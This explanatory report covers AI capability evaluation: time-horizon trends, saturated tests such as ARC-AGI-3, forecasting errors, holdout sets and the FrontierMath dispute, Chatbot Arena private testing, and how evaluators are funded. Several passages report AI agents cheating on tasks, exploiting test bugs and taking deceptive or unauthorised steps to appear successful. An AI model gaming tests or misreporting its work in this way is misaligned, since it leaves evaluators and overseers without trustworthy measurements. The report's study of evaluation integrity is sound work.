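The formula fits these events surprisingly well. Going from 5.3 to 16 hours takes 1.6 doublings, or 166 days if the doubling time is 105 days. Counting from Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, a public model should have outgrown the suite in early May, and an internal model with a 90-day lead in early February. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by about 24 February. Part of the fit is luck, since the doubling time was estimated with hindsight and only selected organisations had Mythos Preview in May. Still, by this calculation METR released version 1.1 less than two weeks before an internal model would outgrow it.

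METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and reported results on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. It adds that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates.

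In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Better human timings would therefore help evaluators most in estimating the level of public models. They would do little to settle which past trend will continue, or whether progress inside a company is faster than progress in its products.

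### Cheating is a different problem

When models score near the maximum on a test suite, evaluators need harder tasks. These don't help if the model gets its score by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far above what the task suite can measure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

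An evaluator who used these three horizons in the illustration would conclude that the next suite needed tasks of about 400, 2,500 or 9,500 hours. These estimates vary more than those based on METR's different doubling times. The rate matters more than the private lead only if the evaluator can measure the public level reasonably well.

None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with skill it hasn't shown, although finding a hidden answer is also a skill that matters in cybersecurity. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts probably affects how often models cheat, so a clearer ban on cheating might have produced better data.

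Long tasks may make cheating more common. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish them or to make it look as if they had. A 2025 automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). An outsider who sees only final answers could easily mistake a test suite full of loopholes for a saturated one and spend months writing harder tasks with the same loopholes.

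### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, set the difficulty of its latest test by what people can do. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a series of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that humans could solve all of the games. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026.

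Models had nearly saturated the test by September. In ARC Prize's published results, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September. The foundation was already running a preview in summer 2025, so it took longer to finish the test than models took to master it.

These scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup, adapted to each developer's system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, 70.3% with the standard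 one.

Whether the test is saturated therefore depends on which setup an evaluator cares about. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much testers had it reason before acting. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, so scores barely differed between weak and strong configurations. ARC-AGI-3 still measures weaker models well enough, since several released in October and November scored below 6%.

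A poor test setup can also hide a model's ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and claimed a better result than Opus 5 with its newest interface and two extra settings. If that is right, the model's true July score was about four times what ARC Prize measured. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out software built for the test. Evaluators studying dangerous abilities might need a looser rule, since an attacker can build whatever software works.

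ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, based on a sample of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize now thinks that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A jump from failure to mastery gives evaluators very little warning, and a test based on human difficulty can't predict when it will happen.

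### How well have outsiders forecast?

Outsiders have mostly expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, though they have sometimes made the opposite error. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. If the working week in METR's November results means about 40 hours, her January range was better than she later thought, and her correction may have been too large. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

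Forecasters made a larger error about what models can do without writing out their reasoning. This ability matters because developers monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that models working this way would have a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached about 30 minutes in September 2026, five months after the forecast.

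Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes an error in the opposite direction. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have led to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of little more than two hours. An evaluator who had prepared for eight-hour models would have wasted little effort, because the longer tasks became useful within months.

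The most worrying result comes from biology. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers then gave the test to human teams and found that existing models had already passed that level.

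The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* were well qualified; 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Developers' advance knowledge of upcoming models can't explain the experts' mistake, which was about models already available. One comparison with human virologists was enough to correct it. The mistake also mattered by the experts' own estimates. They put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including the one they had misjudged. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, they expected the risk to fall back to 0.4%.

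A model can score highly on virology questions without enabling a novice to do the laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, tested how much AI models help with such work in a randomised trial that gave some people access to them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Most participants in the forecasting study then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. An evaluator choosing the difficulty of a biology test might therefore consult good general forecasters as well as virologists.

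Software tests can mislead in the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds the test-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam had to convert scores on a different index into time horizons and employees may give agents unusually awkward jobs. But OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on jobs from its staff than on METR's original tasks. A test suite whose tasks are the right length for the next model can therefore still overstate how much of a researcher's job that model can do.

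Information from inside a company can change forecasts very quickly. Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their dates for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They may be wrong, but they had followed public models closely for years and still found the reported acceleration very surprising.

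### Tests that last longer

Evaluators can change two of the terms in the formula. They can offset a private lead of 90 days by building the suite 90 days faster or by planning to replace it 90 days sooner. MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, probably saves some building time because it uses programs that already exist. It asks an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, so evaluators can raise the difficulty by choosing a bigger program. Agents can already complete versions that would take people weeks.

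Open-ended tasks have no obvious maximum score. METR gave agents eight of them for its spring risk report, including hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

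These tasks measure judgment, which METR's older suite mostly leaves out. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said that much more work was needed. The results are less precise because human experts have to mark every answer, which keeps the number of tasks small, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The tasks can show that a model has become useful at something new, but they are a poor basis for calculating a doubling time.

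Unsolved problems go further, since nobody has an answer for a model to find. OpenAI's mathematics results from October show that this can work on a large scale, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Such problems may also be among the few tasks that take a person a year and can't be split into shorter ones. However, nobody can time a human on a problem that no human has solved, so a success shows that the model is strong but not how strong. The method also suits mathematics much better than biology, where an evaluator can hardly ask a model to solve an open problem in making a virus more dangerous.

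Evaluators can also compare models by giving two of them the same open-ended task and asking a judge which did better. Chess ratings work this way. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%, so a chain of comparisons can cover a wide range of ability without a fixed maximum. But the ratings are relative. Unless human experts with known skills also take part, the ratings can show that a new model is better than the last one, but not that it can help a novice make a weapon. Judges must also be able to recognise the better answer, which gets harder as models become more capable than they are.

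With advance warning, developers would tell evaluators directly how far their internal models are ahead of released ones and how fast they are improving. An evaluator would need the best internal model's scores on a few shared tests, the company's forecast for the next year or so, and a rough idea of which abilities were growing fastest. OpenAI's notice about Astra included no scores or forecast, so evaluators couldn't use it to decide how much harder to make their tests.

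Developers can be wrong about their own models, as Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests, and they also have a stake in what evaluators expect. If a company overstates its progress, evaluators may write tasks so hard that its next model fails nearly all of them and looks safer than it is. If it understates its progress, the model may pass nearly all the tasks, leaving evaluators unable to rule out a dangerous ability. Evaluators can guard against both problems by covering a wide range of difficulty, but many of the tasks they write will turn out to be too easy or too hard.

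## How evaluators keep test questions from developers

Evaluators know far less about the models than developers do, but they write the test questions. To guard against developers training a model for the test, they set aside some questions or answers that no developer should see, called a holdout set, and check whether the model does worse on this set than on the rest of the test.

Withholding questions also protects against accidental exposure. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, and if someone has posted a test online, a model may learn the answers without the developer intending it. Researchers call this contamination.

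### How a leak raises a score

The simplest case is a model that has memorised some of the answers. If it can honestly solve a share s of the questions and remembers the answers to a random share m, its expected score is

s + m·(1 − s)

A model that can solve 30% of the questions and remembers one answer in five will score 44%.

A developer can also train on questions that resemble the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

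A developer can inflate a test score without training on the questions, by choosing the checkpoint that scores highest. Suppose a developer runs a 50-question test on ten equally good checkpoints, each of which would solve 30% of such questions on average. Luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of up to 6.5 points, and at that spread the highest of the ten scores would average about 40%. The inflation would be smaller in practice, because checkpoints from one training run tend to solve the same problems. Staff could make this error innocently, by picking the best checkpoint and then reporting the score they used to pick it.

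A model's score also depends on its setup, including its instructions, its tools and how long it may work. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the 32% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored on a mathematics test in OpenAI's own setup with the 11% it scored in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. None of these is cheating, but a developer that can rerun the questions in private can keep adjusting its setup until the score stops rising, and some of those adjustments will help only with those questions.

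A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. It could train a model to refuse or fail the specific virology questions an evaluator uses, which would make the model look safer than it is. A holdout set can also catch this, because the model would do better on the hidden questions than on the known ones.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models could solve no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's funding became public the same day, when Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking the company for its support.

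*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch AI published in January 2025, explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors could not use them to prepare their models as OpenAI could.

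Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch AI failed to do so systematically, and many of them didn't know. Some might have refused had they known, since helping outsiders measure AI is different from writing practice material for one developer.

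OpenAI promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. A promise about training would also leave a company free to use the problems to compare checkpoints or test research ideas. OpenAI staff denied doing that. The forum user bruce quotes one as saying that the company downloaded FrontierMath long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the checkpoint to announce. If this is accurate, o3's score was not raised by training on the problems or using them to guide development, but outsiders had no way to check the account.

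A holdout set would have helped, but none was finished when OpenAI announced the score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI at first wrote as if the set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, then said that his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's result, but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

Glazer also thought that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer answered that scientists think this way because a scientist caught lying loses a career. A company competing for a whole market may need people to believe a false claim only until it has won. Romer had no evidence that OpenAI had lied, but his argument explains why a company's reputation is a poor substitute for a hidden test.

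Romer also objected to the planned holdout set. OpenAI would receive the statements of the set's 50 problems without the solutions, and he pointed out that the company could pay other mathematicians to solve them. Hiding only the solutions makes coaching slower, more expensive, and hard to pass off as an accident, but doesn't prevent it.

Romer was wrong to predict that Epoch AI would never get to test o3 independently. Epoch AI tested the public version days after its release, and the model scored lower than OpenAI had reported in December. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the December version had used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's tests used 290. Because the tests differed in these ways, the lower score is weak evidence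 for or against coaching.

### What the hidden problems have shown

FrontierMath's original problems now make up Tiers 1 to 3, and Tier 4 adds research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how much of the first version OpenAI had. Of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had every statement and 237 of the solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 53 solutions. Of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 completely. Withholding whole problems partly answers Romer, since a company can't hire people to solve problems it has never received.

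Epoch AI reported results on both groups for three OpenAI models. The first two were GPT-5 Pro, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.2 Pro, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Tier | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
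| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

A coached model should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has, as GPT-5.4 Pro did in Tiers 1 to 3. To judge whether luck could explain such a gap, an evaluator compares it with its standard error:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the scores on the visible and hidden questions, and n₁ and n₂ are the number of each. Suppose a model scores 40% on 250 visible questions and 30% on 50 hidden ones. The standard error is √(0.24/250 + 0.21/50), or about 7 points, so the 10-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors. An uncoached model would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

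Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of hidden questions. With about 136 of them, the same gap would equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the evaluator would miss coaching that really added 10 points about half the time, because chance would shrink the measured gap below the threshold. To catch it four times in five, the evaluator would need about 750 hidden questions, three times the number of visible ones.

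GPT-5.4 Pro's results in Tiers 1 to 3 are close to this example. The gap is 10 points with a standard error of about 7.5, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Epoch AI also found that the gap was not statistically significant.

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the withheld problems. If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time. Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is correct but doesn't rule over-fitting out. The 20 withheld problems may just be easier for AI. If so, over-fitting could raise a model's score on the other 28 considerably and still leave it below the score on the withheld ones. The three models also took the same test, so their results aren't three independent checks.

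Epoch AI could correct for the difference in difficulty by publishing the same split for models from other developers, who never had OpenAI's copy. If Anthropic's models also did much worse on the 28 problems, coaching probably did not affect OpenAI's scores much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% in Tier 4, so whatever OpenAI gained from its exclusive access was not enough to keep it ahead.

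In *Funders*, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It had already promised to tell contributors about both before they take part. It also considers whether a project would leave it full editorial control over what it publishes. These commitments would have prevented the secrecy of 2024, but they don't stop a sponsor from buying access to the questions. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

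### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, because its users write new prompts every day. But it let some developers enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and ten from Google over about the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

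To measure how much this helped, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. A 17-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning about 52% of votes, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The published margins for the identical copies suggest a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. A developer's versions normally differ in quality, so picking the best one also brings a real improvement, and the published score doesn't show how much of the gain was luck. The study's own simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives 50 points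 from 20.

When the researchers entered three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers with many private versions therefore received more of the data that had doubled the win rate in the fine-tuning experiment.

Many of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began it because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely. They disclosed this, and their test with identical copies is easy for others to repeat. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

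A holdout set would not have solved this problem, because every private version was already tested on fresh prompts. Evaluators also have to control how often a developer can take a test and whether it can withdraw a bad result. ARC Prize tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of feedback and says its tests are "not a development tool."

### Questions on a developer's servers

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send it the questions. They arrive on the developer's servers with other users' traffic, and the developer may log them for debugging or to detect misuse. The logs don't contain the answers, but experts or a stronger model could supply those later.

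Even the best-protected part of FrontierMath has this weakness. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the Tier 4 problems on ChatGPT's website, so OpenAI's servers have processed them, including the 20 that OpenAI doesn't officially have. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI collected those 20, but they have stayed secret only if OpenAI chose not to look at them.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two sets of 120 tasks in the ARC-AGI-2 test. ARC Prize has sent one set, which it calls "semi-private", to commercial models, and it keeps the other fully private for its competition. Entrants in the competition hand over their programs, so the organisers can run them without sending the tasks to a developer.

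ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any data from the semi-private tasks. It also switches off web search, since a model's search queries could reveal a task. Epoch AI, by contrast, allowed searching in its tests on company websites. ARC Prize gives its sponsors no access to the hidden tasks. It accepts that some may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the test about once a year.

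ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores start catching up, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The gap can also narrow without a leak, because a model that solves nearly everything will score close to 100% on both. The comparison works best when both sets are equally hard. When ARC Prize verifies an outside entry, it allows a difference of only 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are closely matched, but 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder.

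#### No-retention contracts

Under a no-retention contract, the developer promises not to store the questions after the model has answered them. This gives the evaluator a legal claim if the developer breaks the contract, and makes the questions less likely to end up in training data by accident. But the evaluator can't inspect the developer's servers to check whether it deleted the questions.

Such contracts can also conflict with safety monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that let it keep all traffic with its newest models for 30 days, to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic could have kept the tasks. The policy was a reasonable precaution, but it left the public without an independent score. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable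 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic later offered business customers a system with the same privacy as zero retention.

Evaluators can avoid a developer's servers if the developer has published the model's weights. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company to keep its questions from DeepSeek. The model did equally well there on public tests, but the connection failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems instead of all 290. This made the standard error of the score about 1.7 times larger.

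#### Secure enclaves

For closed models, a secure enclave (the protected hardware that OpenMined has tested on small systems) could replace the promise to delete with a technical barrier. It keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. A test would run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
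2. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, and each side checks that it is the agreed one.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the score.

Both sides still have to trust the maker of the hardware, and a flaw in the program could expose the weights or the questions.

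The two sides would also have to agree on how much of the test output the evaluator receives. If the evaluator gets only a score, it can't check whether the model cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. Full transcripts would allow that check, but they include the model's reasoning, which developers are often reluctant to share.

### What secrecy costs

Few people can check a secret test for mistakes. In May 2026, about 18 months after introducing FrontierMath, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version in June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Models' rankings hardly changed, but their scores rose across the board, so the test had been understating what AI could do in mathematics. Public questions would probably have had their errors found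 sooner. (Errors do have one use: a model that gives the same wrong answer as the evaluator's key has quite possibly seen the key.)

Evaluators don't need to keep unsolved problems secret. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a public test of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

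Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the number of problems the model had solved at least once rose to five. Epoch AI reported these results separately and left the official score at 3%. A developer choosing its best result on Chatbot Arena did not have to make this separation. Later models may learn published solutions in training, but Epoch AI can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ended.

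Evaluators can use a holdout set to check that a model earned its score, but not to decide what to test next. The best scores that Epoch AI reported on Tier 4 rose from 13% for GPT-5 Pro to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro and, after the June corrections, to 88% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported a score of 98%. Keeping problems hidden did not help Epoch AI predict how soon the test would become too easy. Secrecy makes this problem harder to fix, because an evaluator can't ask a developer which hidden questions its next model already solves without revealing those questions. The evaluator could instead share retired questions of known difficulty and ask for the unreleased model's score on them.

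## Who pays evaluators, and what they depend on

OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath because it had paid for the problems. That arrangement was unusual, but nearly every evaluator depends on AI companies in some way. Some charge developers fees, and many use developers' models for free. Some have donors, investors or staff with a financial interest in an AI company. Anyone who wants to test unreleased models needs the developer's permission for each one, so an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, still depends on developers for access.

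### Fees from developers

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges a fair market rate for its work. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Employees with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation. Income from fees lets an evaluator hire people without having to please donors. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some private consultants, also without tying payment to their findings.

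These rules stop a developer from paying directly for a good report, but they don't govern whether it hires the evaluator again. Suppose each contract is worth $500,000 and the developer renews it with probability r each time. The evaluator can then expect r/(1 − r) further contracts. If developers renew 90% of the time with evaluators known for mild reports and 50% of the time with those known for harsh ones, a mild evaluator can expect nine more contracts, worth $4.5 million, and a harsh one can expect one more, worth $500,000. A reputation for harshness would then cost an evaluator $4 million, even though no fee depended on its findings.

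An evaluator under this pressure could favor the developer without falsifying anything. It could agree to a narrower question, or choose tasks so hard that the model fails nearly all of them and looks safe. It could also write that it "found no evidence" of a danger when it could just as accurately write that it couldn't rule the danger out. There is no public evidence that Apollo has done any of this, and its refusal to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that it hasn't.

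Accenture has more at stake than an evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the consulting firm, focused on Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later it named Accenture an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the combined sum. It isn't clear how much of this will pay for evaluating Claude. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

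On the day of that announcement, 18 September 2026, an association of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they assess. Accenture doesn't meet this condition. It has a better case under Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, which rule out equity in the company and financial dependence on it. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic's business. But its consultants help customers adopt Claude, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt that work.

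### Free use of models

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post that several companies also gave METR free access for research when no evaluation was under way.

This support matters most for hard tests, because long tasks use more computing power. Running each of the 228 tasks in METR's suite six times takes 1,368 attempts. If an attempt cost $50, testing one model would cost about $68,000. If longer tasks raised the price per attempt to $500, the total would be $684,000. METR could probably pay that now, but a university group couldn't. When a developer caps free use, an evaluator without other funding has to drop either repeated attempts or the longest tasks, which best distinguish strong models.

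Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but developers' credits as only partly so, because the developer can withdraw them. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computers, data and model access had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition, which counts an evaluator as fully independent only if it can continue without a provider's approval. As a more concrete example, they describe a 2025 international testing exercise in which staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows them running a model.

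Money can replace free use of a public model, because anyone can buy access to it. An unreleased model isn't for sale.

### Donors, investors and former employees

METR's funding has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. In late 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of research. In August 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, which donors may pay over several years.

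The donors METR names include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AISI. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This is stricter than the rule Barnes described, which let employees below the level of senior decision-makers give as long as their donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

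METR's wording of the ban covers employees but not investors. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's wealth. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to the charity Coefficient Giving, also took part in that round. Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

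*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps such connections and concludes that evaluators may only appear independent. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to oil companies' investors paying charities that fund the inspectors. He also criticizes METR using its own conflict policy, which tells staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He expects the reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but thinks public trust depends on the overall structure.

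He is right that readers should know about these stakes, but his map doesn't show that a donor has changed a finding. It also isn't obvious which way a donor would push. An investor in Anthropic loses money if the public comes to distrust its models, but many of METR's donors give because they fear losing control of AI, and an evaluator that depends on them has a reason to keep finding grounds for concern. Donors probably influence what evaluators study more than how they word their results. They have paid for a great deal of work on loss of control, and an evaluator who wanted to study AI's effects on children might have to find other funders.

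Staff also move between companies and evaluators. METR staff helped write AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence and access that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that evaluators using the AEF-1 checklist must state whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. METR could therefore truthfully answer "no" for its assessment of Anthropic, although one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, so this is a fault in the checklist rather than concealment.

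Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025, and METR credited him in the spring report that covered OpenAI. METR had announced his previous job when it hired him, but according to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist doesn't include it. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily copy this rule and still let evaluators hire people who know how developers work.

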